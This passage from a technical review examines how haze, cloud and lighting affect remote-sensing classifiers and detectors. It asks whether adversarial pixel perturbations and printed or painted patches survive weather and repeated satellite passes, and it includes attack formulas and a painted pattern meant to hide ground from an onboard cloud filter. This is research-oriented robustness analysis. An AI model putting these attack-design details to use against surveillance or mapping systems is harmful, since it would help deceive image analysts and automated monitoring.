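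The threshold also does not apply to every classifier. The thickest haze in REOBench also has t = 0.4, yet SatMAE lost an average of 44 points and RVSA 35 across that haze and four thinner levels. The two studies used different networks, training and fog colours, and either result could be typical of a system in use.

### Detectors, with fog, brightness and contrast apart

Separate scores for fog, brightness and contrast are easier to find for detectors than for classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained eleven detectors on clear images from DOTA, a collection of aerial images with 15 classes of object. They used two benchmarks: DOTA-C, which applies 19 standard corruptions at five severity levels each, and DOTA-Cloudy, which adds clouds copied from satellite images, without severity levels. The scores below are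 mean average precision, averaged over the eleven detectors, and the last column gives the range from the worst detector to the best.

| Condition | Mean score | Share of clear-air score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.4 | – |
| Brightness | 63.6 | 83–92% |
| Copied clouds | 59.3 | 79–86% |
| Fog | 51.4 | 65–82% |
| Contrast | 43.8 | 56–71% |

The brightness filter makes the image lighter, so it resembles overexposure more than evening light. It did the least damage of all 19 corruptions. Loss of contrast did more damage than fog, but this order depends on the filters' settings, because level 3 of one filter is not calibrated to match level 3 of another. The average loss from fog was about 30 per cent, somewhat smaller than the 40 per cent that Woo and Lee found with their mixture of weather filters.

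In an example from He and colleagues, detections outside the cloud were almost identical to those in the clear image. Under the cloud, detection of large objects such as planes worsened less than detection of small vehicles. A scene classifier gives the whole image one label, so cloud over any part can affect its result, though it can still use whatever remains visible.

He and colleagues found that a detector handled fog and reduced contrast much better when they replaced its ResNet50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent network of similar size. Its score rose from 49.2 to 63.5 in fog and from 42.5 to 56.0 at reduced contrast, but fell by about one point in clear air.

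Foundation models lose less accuracy as detectors than as scene classifiers. On REOBench's detection test, haze lowered their scores by 3 to 7 points, cloud by 4 to 6, and the combined brightness and contrast change by 4 to 10. SatMAE lost 3 points in haze as a detector, compared with 44 as a scene classifier. Li and colleagues trained the detectors quite differently from the classifiers, so the task may not be the reason. A later model, in *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025), lost 4.4 points on average over all twelve corruptions, compared with 5.5 to 8.5 for the models in the original test.

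### Simulated and real weather

None of these benchmarks runs the same model on real haze and on a simulation of it, so they can't directly measure how far the two differ. Such a comparison needs labelled images, and He and colleagues explain that high-resolution aerial images with real cloud and labelled objects are hard to obtain. Standard fog filters like the one in DOTA-C are designed more for controlled variation than for physical realism, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), and their designers set the severity levels separately for each filter.

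Two simulated hazes with similar transmission can affect a detector very differently. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, includes simulated smoke and simulated dust. The two reduce contrast almost equally at every level, and their average transmission is similar too, about 0.70 and 0.65 at the mildest level and 0.25 and 0.24 at the most severe. Yet one detector found 39 per cent of the people in one haze and only 6 per cent in the other. Knowing t alone is therefore not enough to predict the baseline. Colour and texture may account for the rest of the difference.

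Several teams have put real cloud into their simulations. For DOTA-Cloudy, He and colleagues cut 30 cloudy squares of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels from ten Landsat 8 satellite images. They subtracted the darker background from each square and blended what remained into clear aerial images. The cloud shapes and thicknesses are real, but the scale is wrong. Landsat's colour bands have 30-metre pixels, so each square spans about 31 kilometres, while the aerial images show individual cars. Real cloud over such a small area would usually look smoother or cover the whole image. *Not every day is a sunny day* (2025), a study of land-cover mapping, uses random computer-generated cloud outlines and fills them with brightness values from a completely overcast image by Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission.

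*Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that uses real changes between regions, sensors, periods and data sources. Weather is only one of many influences on scores across these changes. For haze, the best warning is still Zhu and colleagues' finding that haze-removal methods developed on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. Classifiers might also do much worse, or much better, on real haze than on synthetic haze.

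### Does resistance to weather bring resistance to attack?

If classifiers that withstand bad weather also withstood attacks, an owner could choose one for its performance in fog and get some protection from attackers. The most useful evidence comes from Mei and colleagues, who list the five most robust of their 23 scene classifiers for each kind of weather and for white-box pixel attacks.

The five best models in fog were Swin-T, ResNet-101, WRN-101-2, ResNeXt-101 and MobileNetV3-L. Only one of these is among the five best under PGD, and only one under C&W, an attack that searches for a very small perturbation. Of the six attack settings with a ranking, three have one model in common with the fog list and three have two, an average of 1.5. Two lists of five drawn at random from 23 models would share 1.1 on average. The fog list shares three models with the rain list and three with the snow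 list, so models that cope well with one kind of weather do seem to cope well with another.

Top-five lists are a crude measure, and a correlation over all 23 models could reveal a weak relationship that the lists don't show. Mei and colleagues do report that Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, resist both natural noise and attacks better than convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. But only four of the 23 models are Transformers, and none of them is in the top five under PGD. Their advantage was clearest in black-box tests, where perturbations computed on convolutional networks transferred poorly to them. An attacker can avoid this poor transfer by computing the perturbation on a Transformer.

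The result is similar for the detectors in the same study. Under each of four patch attacks, one to three of the five best detectors in fog were also among the five best, with an average of 1.75. Chance alone would give about 1.6, since the study compared 16 families of detector. By contrast, four of the five best in fog were also among the five best in clear air.

Classifiers that differ in how well they handle weather all fail under strong attacks. AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, left all 23 classifiers with less than 0.05 per cent accuracy. Most of the eight networks that Zhuang and colleagues tested kept over 90 per cent of their performance in moderate fog, but PGD on clear images fooled each of them at least 98.7 per cent of the time. PGD, unlike fog, uses the network's weights to choose how to change the image, so a classifier can tolerate a large loss of contrast and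 still be fooled by a small change chosen to mislead it.

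## Pixel perturbations under haze, brightness and contrast changes

No published study appears to have perturbed the pixels of clear satellite or aerial images and then tested the attack on hazy, cloudy or differently lit versions of the same images. In the closest experiments, which used ordinary photographs, most attacks still worked after changes in brightness and contrast. A short calculation for a linear classifier suggests why, and what effects beyond these changes haze would need to have for an attack to fail.

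### A linear classifier in even haze

A linear classifier with two labels computes the score w·J + b, where J is the list of pixel values in the clear scene, w contains a weight for each value, and w·J is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b is the same for every image. Here a positive score gives the true label and a negative score the wrong one. With more than two labels, the score can represent the difference between the true label's score and that of one other label.

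Even haze turns J into tJ + (1 − t)A**1**, where **1** is an image in which every value is 1. The score becomes

w·(tJ + (1 − t)A**1**) + b = t(w·J + b) + (1 − t)(A w·**1** + b)

The hazy score is thus a weighted average of the scores of the clear scene and a blank image as bright as the airlight. The blank image contributes (1 − t)(A w·**1** + b), which is the same for every scene under the same haze.

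Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the clear scene, which changes the score by d = w·δ. Haze that comes afterwards shrinks δ along with the scene, reducing the change in the score from d to td. If the attacker instead adds δ to the image file after the haze, the change stays at d. The table uses a clear-scene score of +2 and d = −3.

| Condition | No attack | δ added before the haze | δ added after the haze |
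|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| t = 0.5, no offset | +1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| t = 0.5, offset +0.8 | +1.8 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| t = 0.5, offset −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −3.2 |

With no offset, haze halves the attacked score from −1 to −0.5, so the classification is still wrong, as it would be even at t = 0.1, where the score is −0.1. Haze reduces the evidence for the true label and the effect of the attack by the same factor, so loss of contrast alone never corrects a linear classifier's error. The attack fails in the third row only because the offset raises the score above zero. Outside this simple case, non-linearity, noise or uneven haze could also make the attack fail.

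The sign of the offset depends on how the classifier labels a blank, haze-coloured image. An offset of +0.8 at t = 0.5 means the blank image scores +1.6, so the classifier assigns it to the true class. With that score, the attack fails once t drops below about 0.62. In the last row, the blank image scores −2.4, and the classifier misclassifies the hazy image even without an attack once t drops below about 0.55. The adjusted success rate excludes images that are misclassified without an attack.

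An attack might therefore fail quickly in haze on pale, featureless scenes such as snowfields, and last longer on scenes that look nothing like haze. An average over all classes could hide both effects. An experimenter can roughly estimate the offset by giving the classifier a blank image of the airlight colour and recording each label's score.

The same formula covers simple changes of exposure and contrast. Multiplying every pixel value by g is equivalent to haze with t = g and A = 0, and leaves an offset of (1 − g)b. Reducing contrast around mid-grey is equivalent to haze with A = 0.5. Adding a constant to every value shifts the score but doesn't shrink the perturbation. These changes make an attack on a linear classifier fail only if they shift the score far enough towards the correct class.

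### Perturbations added to the hazy file

In the last column of the table, haze helps the attacker. Without an offset, the score falls to −2, compared with −1 in clear air, because haze halves the evidence for the true label but not the attack. A linear classifier that fails at a change of 8/255 per pixel in clear air would fail at 4/255 when t = 0.5.

The advantage is less certain for a network, whose response to δ may differ between the clear and hazy images. The advantage matters mainly for universal perturbations, which the attacker fixes in advance. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) computed such perturbations on publicly available networks. They chose one or more of a network's internal units and searched for a single perturbation that would strongly activate them across many images.

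The patterns also worked on overhead scene classifiers built from those public networks, even though the attacker didn't know the classifiers' task or training images. The stronger version, which targets a group of units, cut accuracy by 48 per cent on UC Merced and 60 per cent on AID. These figures measure transfer across models. The linear calculation suggests that such a pattern might work even better over a hazy scene.

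### Where the linear calculation breaks down

If haze only multiplied the scores, it would cause no errors in unattacked images either. But in REOBench, haze reduced some scene classifiers' accuracy far more than others', so the strength of its other effects must vary widely between networks. Perturbations designed on haze-free images may survive best in the classifiers that lose the least accuracy in haze, since haze seems to change little about how these classifiers respond to a scene. It could still change how they respond to a perturbation.

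**Non-linearity.** Many networks are built mostly from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. While the same units stay active, the network is linear, and the calculation applies with the weights for that set of units. Haze can switch units on or off, which changes the weights, so a perturbation that matched the signs of the old weights matches the new ones less well.

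Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how four networks respond when every pixel value is multiplied by the same factor, from 0.1 to 2.0. They used 1,000 unattacked images from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The average loss hardly changed for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. In a linear classifier, multiplying the pixel values by 0.1 would shrink the scores to a tenth of their size, which would greatly reduce confidence and raise the loss, so these networks seem to compensate for contrast internally.

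How closely this resembles haze depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a smaller factor moves every pixel towards black. Most of the four networks are Inception networks, which usually take values from −1 to 1. On that scale, a smaller factor moves every pixel towards mid-grey, as haze with A = 0.5 does.

Lin and colleagues used this property to design an attack. At each step they averaged the gradients for five copies of the attacked image, multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. In terms of the haze equation, they designed the perturbation to work at values of t down to 1/16, with an airlight of zero on whichever scale the network uses. Although their purpose was to fool other models, the attack is a natural candidate for a test in haze. Combined with other techniques, it had an average success rate of 93.5 per cent against networks trained on attacked images.

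Noise and rounding have little effect on attacks against a linear classifier. In the earlier UC Merced example, with weights of size 0.01, an FGSM perturbation of a single 8-bit step moved the score by 7.7. Behind haze with t = 0.1 it would still move the score by 0.77, while random noise with a typical size of ten steps would move it by only about 0.17. Rounding doesn't remove the perturbation if the scene has enough texture, because a shift of a tenth of a brightness level pushes roughly one value in ten to the next level, which preserves the average effect. If noise does destroy attacks on real networks, non-linearity is the likely reason.

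Patchy haze can weaken the scene and the attack by different amounts. Suppose the runway in an airport image contributes +5 to the score and its surroundings contribute −3, for a total of +2. The attack lowers each contribution by 1.5, which brings the total to −1 and makes the classifier wrong. If haze with t = 0.5 covers only the surroundings, it halves their contribution to −1.5 and the attack there to −0.75. Ignoring the light that the haze adds, the attacked score is then 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.75 = +1.25, and the attack fails. If the same haze covers only the runway, the classifier is wrong even without an attack, because the score is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

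Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *AdvHaze* that uneven haze can cause far more errors than uniform haze. They attacked four classifiers of ordinary photographs with haze itself, adjusting it to cause as many errors as possible. When the airlight and the scattering strength each had a single adjustable value for the whole image, the attack succeeded on 2.9 to 9.1 per cent of ImageNet images. When both could vary smoothly across the image, it succeeded on 96.4 to 99.95 per cent.

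The low figures suggest that the offset from uniform haze seldom turns a correct classification into a wrong one, at least within the narrow range that Gao and colleagues allowed. Their haze wasn't quite uniform, because it grew thicker with distance in the photographs. The high figures are for haze shaped by an optimiser, and natural patches would cause far fewer errors. Neither result shows how often haze would restore the correct classification of an image that already carries a perturbation.

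### Brightness, contrast, blur and noise in 2016

The main experiment on altering images after an attack is ten years old. Besides photographing printouts, Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. They then changed the brightness or contrast, blurred the images, added noise or compressed them as JPEG files. For each change they calculated the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working.

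One study compared FGSM with two many-step attacks on one network, Inception v3. The basic iterative attack takes 20 steps of one brightness level each. The least-likely-class attack pushes the image towards the label the network considered least likely, so the network might label a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

| Attack | Brightness or contrast | Blur, noise or JPEG | Printed and photographed |
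|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Under 5% | Lowest of the three | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | Under 5% | Up to 80–90% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | Under 20% | Up to 80–90% | 72.2% |

The last column is for randomly chosen images, 102 for each attack.

The linear calculation predicts the low rates for brightness and contrast, since these changes affect the scene and the perturbation together. It doesn't explain the high rates for noise, which fit the earlier explanation that many-step attacks depend on fine adjustments between pixels. On a truly linear classifier, FGSM would already be the best attack within its budget, and extra steps would not improve it.

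The figures for brightness and contrast may make attacks look slightly too durable, because the destruction rate doesn't account for errors that the change would have caused by itself. Kurakin and colleagues also didn't relate their settings to any haze, so "under 5 per cent" doesn't correspond to a particular transmission. The result suggests that thin, even haze would leave most pixel attacks working on that network, but thick haze might not.

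In the photographs of printouts, the destruction rate also depended on the size of the perturbation. As the budget fell from 16 brightness steps to 2, the rate rose to 61.1 per cent for FGSM and 71.7 per cent for the basic iterative attack. For the least-likely-class attack, the rate was high at every budget and peaked at 90.3 per cent with a budget of 4.

Haze with t = 0.5 halves the contrast of the scene as well as the perturbation, so a 16-step perturbation does not necessarily become as fragile as the 8-step ones in the experiment, which were tested against a scene at full contrast. The comparison holds better for sensor noise, which haze does not reduce. A weak perturbation behind thick haze might therefore fail because of camera noise rather than the haze itself.

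An attack's success also depends on how many labels the user looks at. Kurakin and colleagues found that after the images were photographed, the true label returned to first place for 12.5 per cent of the successful FGSM attacks. Among attacks that had kept the true label out of the network's top five, it returned to the top five in 40.0 per cent. An analyst who sees several suggested labels may therefore still see the correct one when the attack fools an automatic system that uses only the first.

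### The exposure example of 2018

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, describe an attack that survived one increase in exposure but not a larger one. They perturbed a photograph of a dog so that the classifier labelled it "tennis ball" with 75.65 per cent confidence. When they raised the exposure by 50 per cent, the classifier still labelled it "tennis ball", with 76.42 per cent confidence. When they raised it by 100 per cent, the label changed to "golden retriever", with 43.11 per cent confidence.

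Gurbaxani and Mishra describe this as a return to the original class, but the classifier had labelled the unattacked photograph "Labrador retriever", with 58.70 per cent confidence. The attack failed as a targeted attack because the label was no longer "tennis ball", but it still succeeded by a strict untargeted measure because the label was still wrong. Similar scene classes, such as two densities of housing, could cause the same ambiguity in a test on overhead images.

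Clipping may explain why the larger change had an effect. If a 100 per cent increase doubles the pixel values, every value above 0.5 is clipped to pure white, and any perturbation there disappears. A 50 per cent increase does this only to values above about 0.67. The linear calculation does not include clipping, which could matter for overexposed images of pale roofs, sand or snow.

A single photograph can't establish a general exposure threshold for attacks, but this attacked image was much more sensitive to geometry than to light. Rotating it by one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever". Simulating haze on a perfectly aligned image leaves out this source of failure, which a later satellite pass would include.

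### Smooth and fine-grained perturbations

The spatial frequency of a perturbation is how quickly it varies across the image. A checkerboard that alternates between +8 and −8 brightness steps from pixel to pixel has a very high frequency, while a uniform +8 blotch 30 pixels wide has a low one. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduces the checkerboard to less than one step, because the five values of one sign and four of the other nearly cancel, but leaves the middle of the blotch at eight steps.

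A smooth perturbation should therefore survive blur and resizing better. In the haze equation, uniform haze multiplies both patterns by the same factor, t, so neither has an advantage. Real haze also blurs the image a little, because particles scatter light from neighbouring ground into each pixel's line of sight. Woo and Lee's fog filter blurs the image too, so in some simulations smoothness could matter more than the loss of contrast would suggest.

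A smooth perturbation may have no advantage in patchy haze. It works only if the network responds to broad patterns, and patches of haze are broad patterns too, so they might change the score as much as the attack does, in either direction.

The best evidence on smoothness in overhead images comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025). They attacked classifiers that name the type of ship or aircraft in an image, using 7,776 ship images in 42 classes and 9,589 aircraft images in 20 classes. Each pixel could again change by at most 16 brightness steps. They argue that networks respond differently to fine detail, so a fine-grained perturbation tends to depend on quirks of the network it was computed on.

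To favour smoother patterns, they added a second term to the quantity that the attack tries to increase:

L = −z_y + λ‖F(δ)‖₁

Here z_y is the network's score for the true label, and F replaces each value of the perturbation with the average of its neighbourhood. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. Fine patterns largely cancel out in the average, so they add little to this sum, while broad patterns remain. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts compared with lowering the true label's score.

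In one test on ships, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on the network DenseNet-121 and tried them on others. Adding the smoothing term raised the share of images that fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 from 60.5 to 69.9 per cent, but the share that fooled VGG-16 rose only from 96.2 to 97.1 per cent. When they computed the perturbations on Inception-ResNet-v2 instead, the term raised the share that fooled VGG-16 from 34.5 to 44.5 per cent, so it helped most where the perturbations transferred poorly without it.

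More smoothing didn't always make the attack more successful. With perturbations computed on ResNet-34 for aircraft images, raising λ from 0 to 400 increased success against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 47 to 75 per cent. Success against the other networks stayed above 90 per cent up to λ = 200, then began to decline.

All this evidence concerns transfer across models. Liu and colleagues did not make the images hazier or change the light after computing the perturbation.

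The haze patterns of Gao and colleagues are also smooth and transferred fairly well. Patterns computed on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-V3 on 43.5 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 15.0 per cent for the basic iterative attack and 37.2 per cent for a version with momentum. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next. But haze can change pixels by far more than the ten brightness steps allowed for the other attacks, so smoothness may not be why the haze patterns transferred better.

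*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides slightly more direct evidence. It measured destruction rates under rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Perturbations designed to withstand random noise also survived the other changes better than ordinary ones. So resistance to one kind of change can bring some resistance to others, but the paper didn't test haze. The perturbations were made on one network and tested on another, so the rates reflect both how well they transfer between models and how well they survive the image changes.

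### The missing test on overhead scenes

Several studies come close to directly testing pixel perturbations in haze. Mei and colleagues tested fog and pixel attacks separately. Czaja and colleagues attacked with patches and listed more realistic simulation of the sensing process among the next steps. Du and colleagues also used patches, and noted in 2021 that the earlier work had mentioned atmospheric effects but not investigated them to any significant extent. Gao and colleagues found that haze and pixel noise tend to fool classifiers on different images, and left combining the two for future work.

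Part of the material for a simple test is already public in UAE-RS, a collection of attacked overhead images for scene classification and land-cover mapping that Xu and Ghamisi (2022) released in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. They blended images from ten classes into a single mixture, then perturbed each target image so that the early layers of a network responded to it much as they did to the mixture, while also pushing the network's prediction away from the true label. The early layers of different networks respond to similar features, so the attack often works on networks the attacker has never seen.

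An experimenter could apply the haze equation to these images and their clean originals, then calculate adjusted success rates at several values of t. They would first test the network used to compute the perturbations, so that only the weather changes.

Such a test could also separate the possible causes of failure:

- Multiplying the pixel values by t without adding airlight would test the loss of contrast.
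- Adding a constant A(1 − t) would then show the effect of the airlight.
- Replacing the even haze with patches of the same average transmission would show the effect of unevenness.
- Sensor noise and rounding could come last.

If success fell mainly at the second step, the offset would be the likely cause, and attacks on some classes should survive much better than attacks on others. If it fell mainly at the first, the network's non-linearity would matter more.

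A test on real pairs is harder but possible. The RRSHID pairs of Zhu and colleagues come from a satellite camera with 1-metre pixels in black and white and 4-metre pixels in colour, but an experimenter would probably have to add scene labels. RICE-2, which Zhou and colleagues describe, has 736 cloudy images with cloud-free references and masks of the cloudy pixels. An experimenter could use the masks to compare perturbations under the cloud with perturbations beside it.

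The perturbation would still have to pass through the real haze, and an experimenter could estimate the haze's effect from a pair of clear and hazy images. In a small area with roughly even haze, hazy brightness plotted against clear brightness should lie close to a straight line with slope t and intercept (1 − t)A. The roof and pavement in the earlier example, at 0.2 and 0.6 in the clear image and 0.55 and 0.75 in the hazy one, give a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.45, so A = 0.9. The experimenter would compute δ on the clear image, multiply it by the local slope and add the result to the hazy image.

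The months between the two images would make the estimate less accurate. If the sun was weaker on the hazy date, the slope would include the loss of light as well as the haze, which is correct here because weaker light would also dim the pattern. But crop growth and small alignment errors scatter the points and usually flatten the line. The inserted perturbation would then be too weak, and the attack would look more fragile than it is.

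## One patch seen on several satellite passes

Patches, unlike pixel perturbations, have been tested on real satellite images of the same place taken on different dates. Czaja and colleagues designed a patch using one or four images of a place, then pasted it into every image in the sequence. The patch often caused errors, but the success rates probably include the images used to design it. The filters also kept only images taken in good conditions, so the results provide little evidence about haze, cloud or a low sun.

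### The experiment

Czaja and colleagues used the 66 sequences from the Functional Map of the World dataset that passed the filters, each with at least eight images. They attacked CNN-I, a classifier released with the dataset, and kept only images that it classified correctly without a patch. Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Map of the World*, built CNN-I from DenseNet-161, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs.

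Each patch was an opaque square at the centre of the scene, with 60, 80 or 100 coloured elements a side. Each element measured half a metre, so the patches were 30, 40 or 50 metres wide. The attacker knew the model's parameters and tried to make it label the scene "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". Czaja and colleagues tried only these four labels because each patch took about ten minutes to compute.

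The software crops each scene and resizes it to 229 × 229 pixels, so a patch of fixed width on the ground fills less of the image when the scene is larger. In a scene 100 metres across, a 50-metre patch is about 115 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the image. In a scene 500 metres across, it is 23 pixels wide and covers 1 per cent, and each pixel averages the colours of about 19 patch elements. The attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels. They tended to fail on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which usually fill larger scenes.

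### Optimising over several observations

Expectation over transformation comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker solves:

δ* = argmin over δ of E[L(g(x + δ), ℓ) + λD(g(x + δ), g(x))]

Here g is a random transformation, E is the average over all such transformations, and L is the loss for the target label ℓ. D measures how different the attacked image looks from the original, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. At each step the attacker draws a few new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average gradient to update δ.

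For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rescaling, rotation, shifts, noise, and lightening or darkening. All of these have the form g(x) = Mx + b, where M rearranges or multiplies the pixel values and b adds to them. Haze has the same form, since it multiplies the scene by t and adds (1 − t)A, so the method could include haze without new mathematics.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested perturbations of 1,000 ImageNet photographs under new random transformations, and the classifier gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 real photographs and correctly in only 2. It gave a 3D-printed baseball the target label, "espresso", in 59 of 100 photographs and the correct one in 10. A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations.

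Czaja and colleagues replaced the random transformations with actual satellite images:

r* = argmin over r of Σᵢ [L(gᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ gᵢ(r), ℓ) + λD(gᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ gᵢ(r))]

The sum runs over the design images. The ground on date i is xᵢ, and gᵢ is the sensing process on that date, so gᵢ(xᵢ) is the satellite image. The patch is r, and ⊕ pastes it over the image. In this version, D has two parts. One keeps the patch close in colour to the ground it covers, and the other favours patches that follow strong edges in the scene, such as rooflines.

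Only the viewing conditions vary in Athalye and colleagues' version, but here the ground changes too, as crops grow and cars come and go. Real images capture those changes without a simulator, but four images are a small sample. A 50-metre patch of 100 × 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 30,000 adjustable values, so the optimiser can easily find a pattern that depends on accidental details of those four images. Drawing new transformations at every step makes such a pattern harder to find.

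### Success rates and unseen images

The table gives the share of patched images that received the target label, and the share that received any wrong label.

| Patch width | Design images | Target label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

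Success varied widely within a sequence. In one example, a patch made the classifier label the first image of a helipad "office building". The second image looks much the same, but the classifier labelled it "helipad" despite the patch. Czaja and colleagues attribute the patch's failure to subtle differences between the images, and use the example to show how imperfect alignment shifts the patch.

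Effectiveness was measured "across the entire sequence", which appears to include the images used to design the patch. A real attacker would design the patch on archive images taken before it was on the ground, so only success on later passes would count.

The success rate on unseen images has a lower limit. If design images make up a share p of the sequence and the overall success rate is S, the rate on unseen images is lowest when the patch works on every design image:

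lowest rate on unseen images = (S − p)/(1 − p), or zero if this is negative

Suppose every sequence has eight images. With one design image, p (the share of images used for design) is 12.5 per cent, and the lowest possible targeted success rates on unseen images are 0, 3.4 and 7.7 per cent for the three patch sizes. With four design images, p is 50 per cent, and the lowest possible rates are 0, 0 and 6.2 per cent. The benefit of extra design images is equally uncertain, because going from one to four raised targeted success by 19 to 34 percentage points but also turned another 37.5 per cent of each sequence into design images.

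The true rates on unseen images are probably higher than these limits. In the helipad example, "office building" wasn't the patch's target, so the patch missed its target even on the first image, which is a design image in both versions of the experiment. Longer sequences would also raise the limits. If each sequence had 16 images, the largest patch designed on four images must have reached its target on at least 37.5 per cent of the unseen ones. Separate scores for design and unseen images would show the true rates.

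There is stronger evidence that patches cause some kind of error on unseen images. In eight-image sequences, patches designed on one image must have caused errors on at least 29, 35 and 44 per cent of the other images. But there was no control patch, and an opaque square over the middle of a helipad or a fountain could cause many errors whatever its pattern.

Patches of the same size cover the same area, so comparing them helps a little to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. Designing on four images instead of one raised the total error rate by 14 to 18 percentage points. Only the pattern can explain that increase, although it may have come from the additional design images. Covering is also a poor explanation for the targeted successes, since a random square would seldom produce a label chosen in advance from more than 60.

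The number of places limits the precision of all these rates. Images of one place share most of their content, so they are not independent tests. If every image of a place gave the same result, the 53.1 per cent rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### The conditions left out

The filters removed most of the variation in light. They required the sun to be at least 60 degrees above the horizon, and within that range its angle changes the direct light on flat ground by only about 15 per cent.

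The same rule removed most seasonal change outside the tropics. At 45 degrees north, the noon sun is above 60 degrees only from about early May to mid-August. North of about 53 degrees, it never gets that high. The sequences in the full dataset span 3.8 years on average, but the usable images of a place in France or the northern United States would nearly all show summer.

Christie and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of candidate images as too cloudy when they built the dataset, and Czaja and colleagues then applied their 20 per cent limit on recorded cloud cover. According to Christie and colleagues, recorded cloud cover applies to the whole strip that the satellite scanned, not just the cropped image as Czaja and colleagues describe it, and counts only ground that clouds hide completely. Some thin haze may therefore have passed both filters, but the amount cannot be determined from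 the recorded cloud cover.

Czaja and colleagues argue that attackers may have little reason to prepare for steep viewing angles, because the loss of resolution makes such images hard to analyse anyway. But analysts may still rely on images taken under a low winter sun or through thin haze, so attackers may have more reason to prepare for those conditions.

Much of the missing test could be done with existing images. The dataset records the sun's elevation for every image, so an experimenter could design a patch on high-sun images and test it only on low-sun images of the same place, next to a random patch of the same size. The patch would have to darken along with the ground around it, which it did not do in the 2018 test.

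### A painted pattern and a cloud detector

Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, used separate images to design and test their attack. They targeted a network that runs on board a satellite and labels each scene "cloudy" or "not cloudy". Its makers call it a detector, but it gives one label to the whole image, so it is a two-class scene classifier. The satellite transmits only scenes labelled "not cloudy", so a painted pattern that made the network label clear ground "cloudy" would keep the area out of the archive.

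They optimised the pattern over 2,000 scenes and set aside 400 others for testing. At each step they placed it at a random position and angle, and added noise and brightness changes to imitate different lighting. They also restricted its colours to mixtures of 80 exterior paints. They measured how much light each paint reflects and multiplied the result by a standard sunlight spectrum for a sun about 42 degrees above the horizon.

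This design is better than Czaja and colleagues' for testing whether a pattern works on unseen scenes. It is worse for testing changes over time, because the 400 test scenes are not later views of the scenes used to design the pattern, and the changes of light are simulated. The network's "not cloudy" class can include scenes with up to 70 per cent cloud, so some test scenes may have been partly cloudy. Du and colleagues could not test the painted pattern from orbit.

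### Classifiers that combine several dates

Czaja and colleagues appear to have scored each image separately, but CNN-I normally combines all the images of a place. It adds up each label's probabilities across the images and chooses the label with the highest total. Christie and colleagues found that combining images this way raised CNN-I's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) from 0.618 to 0.678.

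Combining images from several dates can help either the attacker or the defender. In an invented example, a classifier adds up the probabilities from eight images of the same place. Where the patch works, the target label gets a probability of 0.9 and the true label 0.05. Where it fails, the target gets 0.05 and the true label 0.6. If the patch works on three images, the totals are 2.95 for the target and 3.15 for the true label, so the classifier still labels the place correctly. If it works on four, the totals are 3.8 and 2.6, so an attack that succeeds on only half the images gives the whole place the wrong label.

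Semantic change detection compares two aligned images of a place taken on different dates, marks the pixels where the land cover has changed, and names the cover before and after. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six such models on four datasets. They used PGD with a perturbation limit of 2/255 on the first image, the second or both.

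The table shows how much each attack reduced the models' F-scores for naming changed land cover, as a percentage of the score without an attack. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Image perturbed | Labels for first date | Labels for second date | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 84–91% | 30–59% | 60–73% |
| Second only | 25–58% | 82–89% | 53–70% |
| Both | 86–91% | 84–90% | 85–90% |

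Perturbing only one of the two images cut the overall score by more than half. It also made the labels for the other date less accurate, though that date's image was unchanged. A clean image from an earlier pass therefore does not guarantee correct labels for that pass. The effect on the unchanged date was smallest in EGMSNet, which compares the dates by subtraction, and largest in FoBa, which multiplies and joins their features. The models differ in many other ways, so the method of comparison may not be the cause.

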